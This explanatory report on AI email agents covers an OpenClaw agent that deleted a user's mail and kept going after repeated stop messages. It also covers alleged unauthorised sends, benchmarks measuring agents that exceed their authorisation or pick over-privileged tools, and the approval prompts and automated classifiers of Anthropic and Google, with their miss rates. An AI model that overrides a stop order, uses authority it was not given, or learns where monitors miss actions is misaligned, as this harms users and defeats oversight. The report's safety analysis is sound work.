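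The screenshot shows the agent running commands to find and delete mail. One plan, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

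Accounts differ on how much mail Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. If the agent moved the mail to Gmail's Trash, as the "Nuclear option" suggests, she could probably have restored it.

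Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the host application replaces older text with a summary and continues from that. Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost in the process. The summary may have kept the job of clearing out old mail but dropped the instruction to wait.

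This is plausible, but Yue wasn't sure it was the full explanation. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop, since she sent them after the deletions began. Perhaps the host held them back until the agent finished its current run. OpenClaw had a list of phrases that abort a run, and version 2026.2.24 added more, according to the Openclaw Newsletter, which doesn't connect the change to Yue's case. A stop command is much more reliable if the host ends the run without waiting for the model to read the message.

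When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This reply is weak evidence against compaction as the cause, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction. The agent also saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule is more likely to survive compaction than a chat message, but the model can still fail to follow it.

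### What a read-only token would have changed

An agent only needs to read mail to suggest deletions, so *N* = {read} for this task. Yue's agent evidently also had permission to delete mail, since it trashed hers. Its excess authority probably included sending, because the only Gmail scopes that let an app trash received mail, gmail.modify and mail.google.com, also let it send. The agent could therefore have emailed Yue's contacts, unless the program it used to reach Gmail had no sending function.

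If the agent had held only a gmail.readonly token for this inbox, compaction might still have removed the instruction and the agent might have issued the same commands, but Gmail would have refused them. The accounts where it really was archiving mail would have needed a separate token with broader permissions.

Yue presumably wanted to delete some of the mail, which a read-only agent can't do. A separate program could take the list of messages she approved and trash only those. No deletion could start until she approved a list, whatever remained in the model's context. This separates choosing messages from deleting them, in the same way that drafting can be separated from sending.

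### Three reports of unrequested sending

Yue published her instruction to the agent and a screenshot of what it did. Three later reports of assistants sending messages without permission have much less supporting evidence.

Instinct is an AI personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. In August 2026, the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* described testers' alarm that the assistant had sent emails without consent and kept accessing their inboxes after they revoked its permission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise press reports. It classed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because it found no documented harm.

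That month, the same monitor also covered ChatGPT's integration with Apple's Messages app. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent*, a security flaw let ChatGPT send messages without the user's approval. The summary, again AI-generated, doesn't describe the flaw.

In September, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports this as an allegation.

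| Case | Reasonably well established | Alleged | Company's reply | Permission and approval settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct | It was in private testing, and testers raised concerns | It sent email without consent and kept access after testers revoked it | None known | Unknown |
| ChatGPT and Messages | The link lets ChatGPT read and answer messages | It can send without approval | None known | Unknown |
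| Email to the FBI | A user made the claim publicly | ChatGPT sent the email without permission | None known | Unknown |

The missing settings matter because "sent without approval" could describe several failures. The host application might have had no approval step, or the user might have turned it off months earlier by choosing "always allow". The user might have approved the message without reading it. Or the host might have skipped a required check, which would be an ordinary security flaw.

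If the FBI claim is true and ChatGPT used its Gmail connection, its token must have allowed sending, or Gmail would have rejected the request. The user may not have known this, because Gmail's older drafting scopes also allow sending. A copy in the sent folder would show that the message left the account, but the host's log of tool calls and approvals would be better evidence of whether ChatGPT sent it and whether the user agreed.

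The claim that Instinct kept its access also has more than one possible explanation. Testers may have disconnected their accounts inside the app while the company still held working refresh tokens. Or Instinct may have kept using mail it had already copied, which would fit the OECD summary's mention of persistent data retention. Users can make the refresh tokens useless by revoking the app's access in their Google or Microsoft account, because the mail service then stops issuing it new access tokens. Revoking access doesn't delete copies the company already has. Yue might also have been able to stop OpenClaw by revoking its access from her phone, though possibly with a delay.

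### How often agents overstep

Individual incidents can't show how common this behaviour is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill tried to measure it with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed short-lived agents.)

They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned each into a test task. They then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. In their opening example, which is very close to Yue's case, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself.

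Each task has three parts:

- an instruction from the user
- a list of outcomes that count as completing the task
- a list of actions outside the user's authorisation

An agent oversteps if it takes any action on the last list, whether or not it finishes the task or causes harm. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it oversteps because it first used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

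The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible and made sure the agent could always finish the task without them. A simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. The benchmark therefore measures how agents behave when no permission or approval step stops them.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, or how much a model works through a problem before acting. They ran each one in three host applications: OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. They ran 286 tasks in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results and agreed with a human about whether the agent had overstepped in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

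Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The table gives the rates for each model, averaged over the three hosts.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.7% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often, while the overall rate hardly changed. The kit hosting the model also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort overstepped 10.5% of the time in OpenAI's kit, the lowest rate of any configuration, but 17.8% of the time in Anthropic's. The highest rate was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in OpenAI's kit.

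Some tasks contained malicious instructions, so the researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether the pressure was malicious or ordinary. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% with ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or an urgent item next to the one the user asked about. Another ordinary pressure was a collection so large that the agent loses an early detail defining what it may do, which closely matches Yue's explanation. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent the failures under ordinary pressure.

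Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. They based the tasks on known failures and put some kind of pressure into each one, so ordinary tasks are probably much safer. They also kept the boundary out of everything the agent saw, so the results don't show how well agents follow an explicit order like Yue's. On the other hand, the benchmark misses any overstep that isn't on a task's list, and its five-minute limit excludes the long jobs in which agents are most likely to lose an instruction.

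A smaller experiment ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%, so the failures seem to cluster in particular pairs. A workflow that has behaved well for weeks will therefore probably keep doing so under the same conditions, but it might not if they change, as they did when Yue moved from a toy inbox to her real one.

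Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since the agents may have asked more often on easier tasks. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after its first forbidden action. An approval step in the host is better because it doesn't depend on the model asking in time.

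### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

Agents can also choose a more powerful tool than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios, as cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026).

Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have broader powers or bypass safeguards. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools use the company's normal HR process, while one of the others writes directly to the employee database.

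To see how agents handle setbacks, the researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The agent had five turns, and its choice counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Three of the 11 models were below 10%. Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

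An email agent might do something similar if its drafting tool timed out and it also had a sending tool, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this. An agent whose user has asked it to "get back to Sam" could easily treat sending a message as another way to draft one, even though it isn't really.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and measured the effect of an instruction to follow least privilege. It told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry or try other tools at the same level first. These are the results for the five larger models:

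| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one: no instruction | The same, with the instruction | Powerful tool at any point, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 9.9% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.0% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The last column shows that, even with the instruction, three of the models used a powerful tool in more than half of the scenarios. They usually tried each ordinary tool once and then switched, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. The original measure, by which the instruction worked very well, doesn't count these switches, so it understates how often agents used authority they didn't need.

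The researchers also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. Together with the instruction, the labels reduced GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools at any point to 2.4% and Qwen3.5-397B's to 39.3%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's caution often kept it from completing the task. It would try the three ordinary tools, get three errors and report that it couldn't finish. Even with the instruction, it completed only 32% of scenarios. For an email agent, this is usually the better way to fail, since a user can deal with a missing draft more easily than with a message that shouldn't have been sent.

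### Instructions compared with enforced permissions

An instruction works only if the model still has it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Yue's assistant may have lost the instruction, while the two benchmarks mostly measure failures to interpret or follow instructions. A token's scope limits what an assistant can do even when an instruction fails in one of these ways.

If an agent overstepped on ordinary tasks at a twentieth of AuthorizationBench's rate, or in about 1% of runs, and ran once a day, it would overstep three or four times a year. A least-privilege instruction removed about three-quarters of the early use of powerful tools by Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.2. An equally effective instruction here would still leave about one overstep a year. That seems fine for archiving newsletters, but many people wouldn't accept it for email to clients.

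Instructions are still useful because they can express limits that permissions can't. No Gmail scope means "suggest deletions and wait for my answer", and none can distinguish a promotion from a contract. An agent with permission to delete promotions can therefore also delete contracts, unless its instructions or some other check prevent it.

An approval step can enforce some limits that scopes can't express. If the user types "Confirm before acting" into the chat, it is only a request. If the host application instead holds each deletion until the user agrees, compaction can't remove the rule, because it was never in the model's context window. Claude, for example, has approval settings for the tools it uses.

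People may get used to approving requests, as Wong feared they would with Outlook's warnings. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

### What better models might change

Larger context windows and better summaries should make the failure Yue described less common. Training can help too. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use powerful tools only as a last resort, and its rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities.

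General safety training may not have the same effect. The researchers also tested AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing tools with limited privileges for harmless ones, so developers probably need to train for both.

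AuthorizationBench gives little reason to expect that more capable agents will automatically stay within their instructions. Across the 24 configurations, how often agents completed tasks did not correlate with how often they overstepped. However, nearly all of the configurations completed more than 80% of tasks, a fairly narrow range, and the study didn't test Claude Opus 5.5, the model it used as a judge. Stronger models might do considerably better.

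Some requests are unclear even to people. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also included the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the AI judge didn't. A better model could notice the ambiguity and ask the user, though it can't always know what the user would have wanted.

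Better models may also lead users to take more risks. Yue said she got overconfident because the agent had worked for weeks on the toy inbox. As failures become rarer, people will probably let agents work on larger mailboxes and run unattended more often, so the total number of mistakes could fall more slowly than the error rate.

Better judgement matters most when the agent must have send permission. The reminder agent from the earlier example needs to email attendees, and a permission scope can't stop it from reminding them about a meeting the organiser cancelled an hour ago.

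## Claude's Gmail connection: from reading to drafting to sending

Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, could only read mail when it was first connected to Gmail in April 2025. Later it could write drafts, then send mail with the user's approval, and by late 2026 it could sometimes send without asking. Anthropic has also published data on how often people approve an agent's requests and how often an automated check makes mistakes, so this is a good case for judging how well approval works as a safeguard.

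### How the connection changed

| Stage | Start | What Claude could do in Gmail | Who decided to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15 April 2025 | Search and read mail | The user |
| Drafting | Probably later in 2025 | Save drafts too | The user, in Gmail |
| Sending with approval | 18 August 2026 | Send, reply and forward too | The user, in Claude, by default |
| Auto mode | Late October 2026 | The same | Claude, unless an automated check objected |

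Claude's Gmail connection began as a beta for paying users, according to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025). Anthropic's help page from this period, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, stated that Claude couldn't create or modify emails, and Digital Watch's *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs* confirmed that it couldn't send them.

It is harder to tell when Claude began drafting emails. Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025), a page for the server behind the connection, lists composing drafts among the server's functions, but the page's only date is a copyright year. Claude still couldn't send emails in mid-July 2026, when Dash (2026) complained about this in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*.

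The announcement that Claude could send email came on 18 August, according to Powerdrill (2026), a software vendor's blog, and Android Authority (2026) reported it the next morning. The user still had to ask Claude for a reply, and by default Claude then asked for approval before sending it. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for the change, so a company that relied on them to track Claude's abilities would have missed it.

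On 22 October, Anthropic updated its August article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that, from the following week, Auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews Claude's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

Anthropic's current help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, didn't mention Auto mode in late October. By late November, Anthropic had added that Claude can send, reply and forward in Auto mode without asking, unless a check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. It also added a warning: "The check can miss risky actions."

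The help page still describes approval as the default outside Auto mode, but Auto mode is now the default for many paying users. In a new conversation, Claude may therefore be able to send mail without asking them, even if they have never changed a setting.

In December 2026, Anthropic's guide to the Gmail connector was out of date. It still said the connector could read emails but not create, send or modify them. The connector's page in Anthropic's directory, *Gmail*, lists 24 tools, including send_message, reply and forward. A user who trusted the guide would connect a mailbox without knowing that Claude could send from it.

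### What Google's consent screen mentioned

Google's consent screen probably mentioned sending while Claude could still only draft. O'Callaghan reports that it did in *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide from the email assistant company Fyxer, and says Anthropic explained that the sending function was off. This account is secondhand, and Fyxer sells a related product, but it fits Google's older scopes for creating drafts, all of which also allow sending.

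If so, Gmail would probably always have accepted a send request made with Claude's token, and the limit came from the tools Claude was given. Dash counted six tools in July 2026, but the article names only five, none of which could send. O'Callaghan called the limit "a design decision rather than a technical wall".

With the limit in the tool list, new tools could turn a drafting agent into a sending agent without the user granting any new permission to Google. It isn't clear whether existing users saw another consent screen in August. The connector's supplier seems to have changed too, since Anthropic's 2025 page credits Anthropic as the maker and Powerdrill found it marked "Made by Google". (Google's server has an approval step of its own.)

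Anthropic handled Microsoft 365 differently. In July 2026 it gave Claude tools to draft and send Outlook mail, and an administrator had to consent to a larger set of permissions before anyone could use them. The comparison with Gmail isn't exact, because the Microsoft connector went from searching mail to sending it without a drafting-only stage. Even if Anthropic had introduced drafting first, sending would have needed a further Microsoft permission.

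When Claude could only draft mail, it could already create calendar events and respond to invitations, which gave it an outbound channel.

### Who can change the settings

Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes three settings for each Gmail tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block". Read-only tools default to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete default to "Needs approval".

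| Decision | Personal plan | Team or Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Gmail | The user | An owner enables the connector, then each member signs in |
| Let Claude send without asking each time | The user | Members, if an owner permits it |
| Remove the sending tools | The user | Each member; on Enterprise plans, administrators can also do it for whole roles |

Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* also defines three modes for the session as a whole. In Manual, Claude asks before each action. In Auto, the check reviews actions and Claude pauses to ask when needed. In Skip, Claude acts without asking and nothing checks its actions.

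Users who want to approve every email should choose Manual, or set the sending tools to "Always ask" where Anthropic offers that option. Leaving the tools on their original setting isn't enough, because Auto mode can let them run without approval.

A user can also return to the drafting stage by blocking send_message, reply and forward. The host application enforces this limit, as it did the old one, so the tool list is still worth checking from time to time. Anthropic warns in its directory that it doesn't control which tools a connector's developer offers and can't verify that they won't change.

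### Arguments for and against letting Claude send

Some users saw little use in a connection that could only draft emails. Dash called it "practically useless" and asked what the point was of a Gmail connector that couldn't send or delete. Dash was promoting a replacement from a company called Composio, so the complaint is partly an advertisement. But Schoon's news report, *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, also called the lack of sending "a notable omission".

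Dash's article also contains a better argument for the change, perhaps unintentionally. Composio's connector has more than 61 tools, including seven for deleting things, and turns them all on by default. If a strict limit drives people to connect something like this, they give the agent far more excess authority than it would have if Anthropic had offered sending with an approval step. Zhang, Su and colleagues predicted that people would find this sort of workaround when security mechanisms are too burdensome.

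The objections were mostly about Claude sending messages that the user hadn't read. In TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, one user jokes that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". Another worries that Claude will reply to a client and reveal the user's costs or another client's intellectual property. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* warns that a rogue browser extension could also get Claude to send mail, citing a flaw researchers had found in Claude for Chrome. It recommends requiring approval for every message.

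In August, this recommendation matched the default, so the objections applied mainly to users who had turned approval off. They apply much more widely now that Auto mode is the default on several plans.

The time saved by letting Claude send email depends on how the user works. Someone who reads every reply first saves only the step of opening Gmail and clicking Send. The larger saving comes from replies that nobody reads first, which are the ones critics worry about. Claude can also run scheduled tasks while the user's devices are off. If it drafts a reply at 3 am, the reply stays unsent until the user wakes up, but in Auto mode Claude may send it before then.

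Some people still prefer drafts. Apache Magpie, a project whose tools help handle incoming security reports, uses Claude's Gmail connection to read mail and draft replies, but never to send them. A person edits and sends each draft.

### How carefully people approve requests

Anthropic's data on approval comes from Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for the user's approval before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands may have been fine, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

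The better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Auto mode's check, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

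Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking these testers to approve everything the check had allowed would have stopped only six more commands, out of 116.

The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

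The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Someone approving an email to their own client knows the client and will be embarrassed if the message is wrong, so they would probably catch more than 13.6% of bad messages. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply to email, because the fiftieth email of the day is also tedious to check.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

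### What the automated check can miss

The check is a separate language model used as a classifier. In the Claude Code version, it receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the results that tools return. Claude therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and malicious text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Another component scans what Claude reads and warns Claude if the text looks like an attack.

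The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude has to find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

These are the error rates Anthropic has published:

| Test | Number of cases | Result |
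|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude went too far | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not given | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

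The first three rows come from Anthropic's earlier tests, and the check has improved since then. The first row is still the most relevant to an agent that oversteps, because Claude attempted these actions in real work. But it covers only 52 cases, so a 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Requests about email, such as "Sort out Thursday's meeting", are often just as vague.

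If the check works the same way for email, it also has no access to the message Claude is answering. It might flag Claude sending a salary list to an unfamiliar address, since the proposed action includes both the address and the text. But it couldn't compare the account number in a reply with the one on the original invoice. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in Claude Code, where the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier Claude looked up from one it made up.

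Results against deliberate attacks look better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and no attack succeeded in Auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without Auto mode, so nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves, and the test reveals very little about what the check adds.

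These results are all for Claude Code, and the rates for email could be quite different. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. A message with bank details or a legal commitment seems to deserve the same review.

### Estimating how many harmful messages get through

A simple formula helps to compare a person with an automated check:

expected harmful messages sent = *M* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

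Here *M* is the number of messages the agent tries to send, *h* is the share that would do harm, and *c* is the share of harmful messages that the reviewer catches.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages and 1% of them, or ten, are harmful. The catch rates below are invented for illustration, but the second and third are close to the results of Anthropic's experiment.

| Reviewer | *c* | Calculation | Harmful messages sent |
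|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 | 10 |
| Tired person | 15% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Automated check | 85% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Careful person | 90% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 1 |

The tired person answers 1,000 questions and prevents only one or two harmful messages. The automated check does much better than the tired person but slightly worse than the careful one. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code's Auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

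The three quantities also affect each other. A person's catch rate falls as the number of requests rises, so somebody who is careful with 20 messages a day may be tired by the time they reach 100. Removing the requests can also increase *M*. If Auto mode leads the user to have the agent send 6,000 messages, the check lets nine harmful ones through, slightly more than the tired person did with 1,000. This may still be worthwhile, because the agent has handled far more mail.

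The formula gives all harmful messages equal weight, which is often unrealistic. A clumsy reply to a colleague counts as much as a leaked list of salaries. Anyone choosing between reviewers should therefore look at which mistakes each one misses. A person skimming might still catch a rude sentence that the check misses, while the check might be better at catching a password in the ninth paragraph.

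### Pressing Send and clicking "approve"

Sending an agent's draft from Gmail and clicking "approve" in a chat each authorize one message, but people may catch more mistakes with one method than the other. No published study seems to have compared the two directly.

The nearest evidence is again from Claude Code, where users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of the permission prompts. People evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them. But the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently. A finished email resembles a plan in some ways and a permission prompt in others.

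Reviewing an email as a draft in the mail program probably works better than reviewing it in an approval prompt. The user opens the draft when they're ready, sees it beside the rest of the conversation, and can correct a wrong figure on the spot. An approval prompt interrupts another task, and clicking "approve" is the easiest way to get back to it.

The chat has some advantages too. The user may have just discussed the message with Claude and remember exactly what they wanted to say. A draft is harder to judge a few days later, and someone with 40 drafts waiting may send them as mechanically as they would approve 40 prompts. As with Outlook's warnings, the prompt's usefulness also depends a lot on whether it shows the recipients and the text.

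Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly small experiment. They would give office workers a batch of replies written by an agent, a few of which contain a wrong recipient or a changed account number. Half the workers would send the replies from a mail program, and half would approve them in a chat. The researchers would compare the share of errors each group caught and whether that share fell as the batch went on. Until someone does this, the mail program looks like the safer choice for messages that matter, mainly because the user can fix a mistake there without rejecting the whole message.

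## Google's Gmail server for AI agents: approval enforced by the mail service

Claude's approval prompts come from Anthropic's software, so they protect a user only when that software displays them. Google runs an MCP server for Gmail that can hold a message until the user confirms it, even if the host application doesn't request approval. The server offers much less protection against a host designed to deceive the user, and an app can avoid it by sending through the ordinary Gmail API.

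### How the server gained its sending tools

Google released the server as a developer preview on 22 April 2026, with tools for reading mail, creating drafts and labelling messages. In August, Google's setup guide listed nine tools, none of which could send mail. By early December, Google listed 30, including send_message, reply and forward.

The exact date of the change is uncertain. The server became generally available on 24 November, according to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). On 26 November, Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reported that the sending tools existed but that Google's page on usage quotas reserved them for partners. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported that the additions included sending, replying and forwarding. Google's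 December guide doesn't mention partners and lists the same tools for every supported type of sign-in. Google may have opened the tools to everyone that week, or the restriction may still apply. Partner access would explain how Claude could already send mail while, by Smith's account, independent developers' agents could only leave drafts.

Smith also complained that these agents couldn't edit a draft after creating it. To revise a reply, an agent had to create a second draft and leave the first one behind. The restriction led to clutter, but it also kept agents from changing a draft the user had already read. The December list includes update_draft, so developers who want that protection now have to block the tool themselves.

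Google says that agents that look up the server's tools on each run will get its improvements automatically. An agent set up in August to draft replies could therefore have found send_message on its list in December. Developers can check for new tools with a tools/list request, which returns every tool on the server. Google's example of the request doesn't include an access token, so a developer could run it daily and get an alert when the list changes.

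Before the Gmail server could send email, an agent could already message people if its user also connected Google's server for Chat, a workplace messaging service. *New* (2026), Google's announcement of the public preview in May, lists drafting and searching for Gmail but "reading/sending replies" for Chat.

### One send request, step by step

Google's confirmation uses an MCP feature called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes it as a standard way for a server to request information from the user through the client, the part of the host that connects to the server. In form mode, the server sends a question and a description of the answer it needs, and the host displays them as a form.

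Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a colleague, Ariel, that they approve the marketing plan. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The model writes a call to send_message with Ariel's address, a subject and the text.
2. The host attaches the user's access token and passes the call to Google's server.
3. The server checks the token's scopes and the administrator's policies. If either rules out the call, the request ends here.
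4. The server holds the message and returns a form that asks the user to confirm.
5. The host displays the form, and the user accepts or refuses.
6. The host passes the answer back. If the user accepted, Gmail delivers the message.

Google also treats some other actions as sensitive, such as changing shared calendar events, updating or trashing files, and accessing shared data. Its examples don't include creating a mail filter or sending a Chat message, so anyone who connects an agent should test whether those trigger a form too.

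The rule that requires confirmation is on Google's server and never enters the model's context window. Compaction may have erased Summer Yue's instruction to wait, but it couldn't have erased this rule, and a malicious email can't make the server skip it.

### What the form depends on

The form's main weakness is that it reaches the user through the host. If a compromised host shows a false message or answers "yes" itself, the server receives the same answer it would get from a careful user. Google's form therefore meets only half of the condition for surviving a compromised host, because the mail service issues the approval request but relies on the host to deliver it.

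MCP also has a URL mode, which could meet the other half. In this mode, the server directs the user to a web page for sensitive interactions that shouldn't pass through the client. Google could use such a page to show the true recipient and text, with its own Send button. The table compares this hypothetical page with Google's form and with a host's own prompt.

| What goes wrong | Host's own prompt | Google's form | Page on Google's site |
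|---|---|---|---|
| An email misleads the model | User can refuse | User can refuse | User can refuse |
| The host has no prompt, or the user turned it off | Message goes out | User can refuse | User can refuse |
| The host shows false text or answers for the user | Message goes out | Message goes out | User can refuse |
| The host sends through the Gmail API instead | Message goes out | Message goes out | Message goes out |
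| The user approves without reading | Message goes out | Message goes out | Message goes out |

Google's form of approval helps most in the second row. Many companies build hosts, and some will leave out an approval step or let users turn it off and forget about it. A user who connects three hosts to the same mailbox gets Google's approval request in all three.

The page would do better in the third row, but users would have to leave the chat for each message, and attackers could imitate the page. An agent that controls the user's browser might also be able to press the button itself.

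No technical measure in the table helps with the last row, and Google's form could become as routine as the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. A user may even see both Google's form and the host's own prompt for the same email. To avoid such duplicates, Google lets hosts reduce their general prompts when they connect to a server that requests approval itself, though it tells developers to keep the host's permission rules active. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention. Before reducing its prompts, the host should check that Google's form covers every action they covered.

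It isn't clear whether the form still appears in Claude's Auto mode, in which Claude can send email without asking the user. Google enforces its prompts "based on user and administrator policies", so perhaps a policy can waive the form. If it does still appear, Auto mode removes only Anthropic's approval prompt. A user can check by having Claude send them a test message in Auto mode.

Google's servers also keep audit logs. These would be useful in a dispute like the one over ChatGPT's alleged email to the FBI, because a log kept by the mail service doesn't rely on the host to report events accurately. But a recorded "yes" proves only that the host returned that answer, and a person may never have seen the question.

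### Two addresses for the same server

A host has to support form elicitation before it can display Google's question, and not every host does. Google therefore offers two endpoints, which are web addresses where a host can reach the server:

- **/mcp/v1** is for hosts that can display forms. It offers every tool and full results.
- **/mcp/v1self** is for hosts that can't. It offers only the tools and results that work without a form under Google's default policy.

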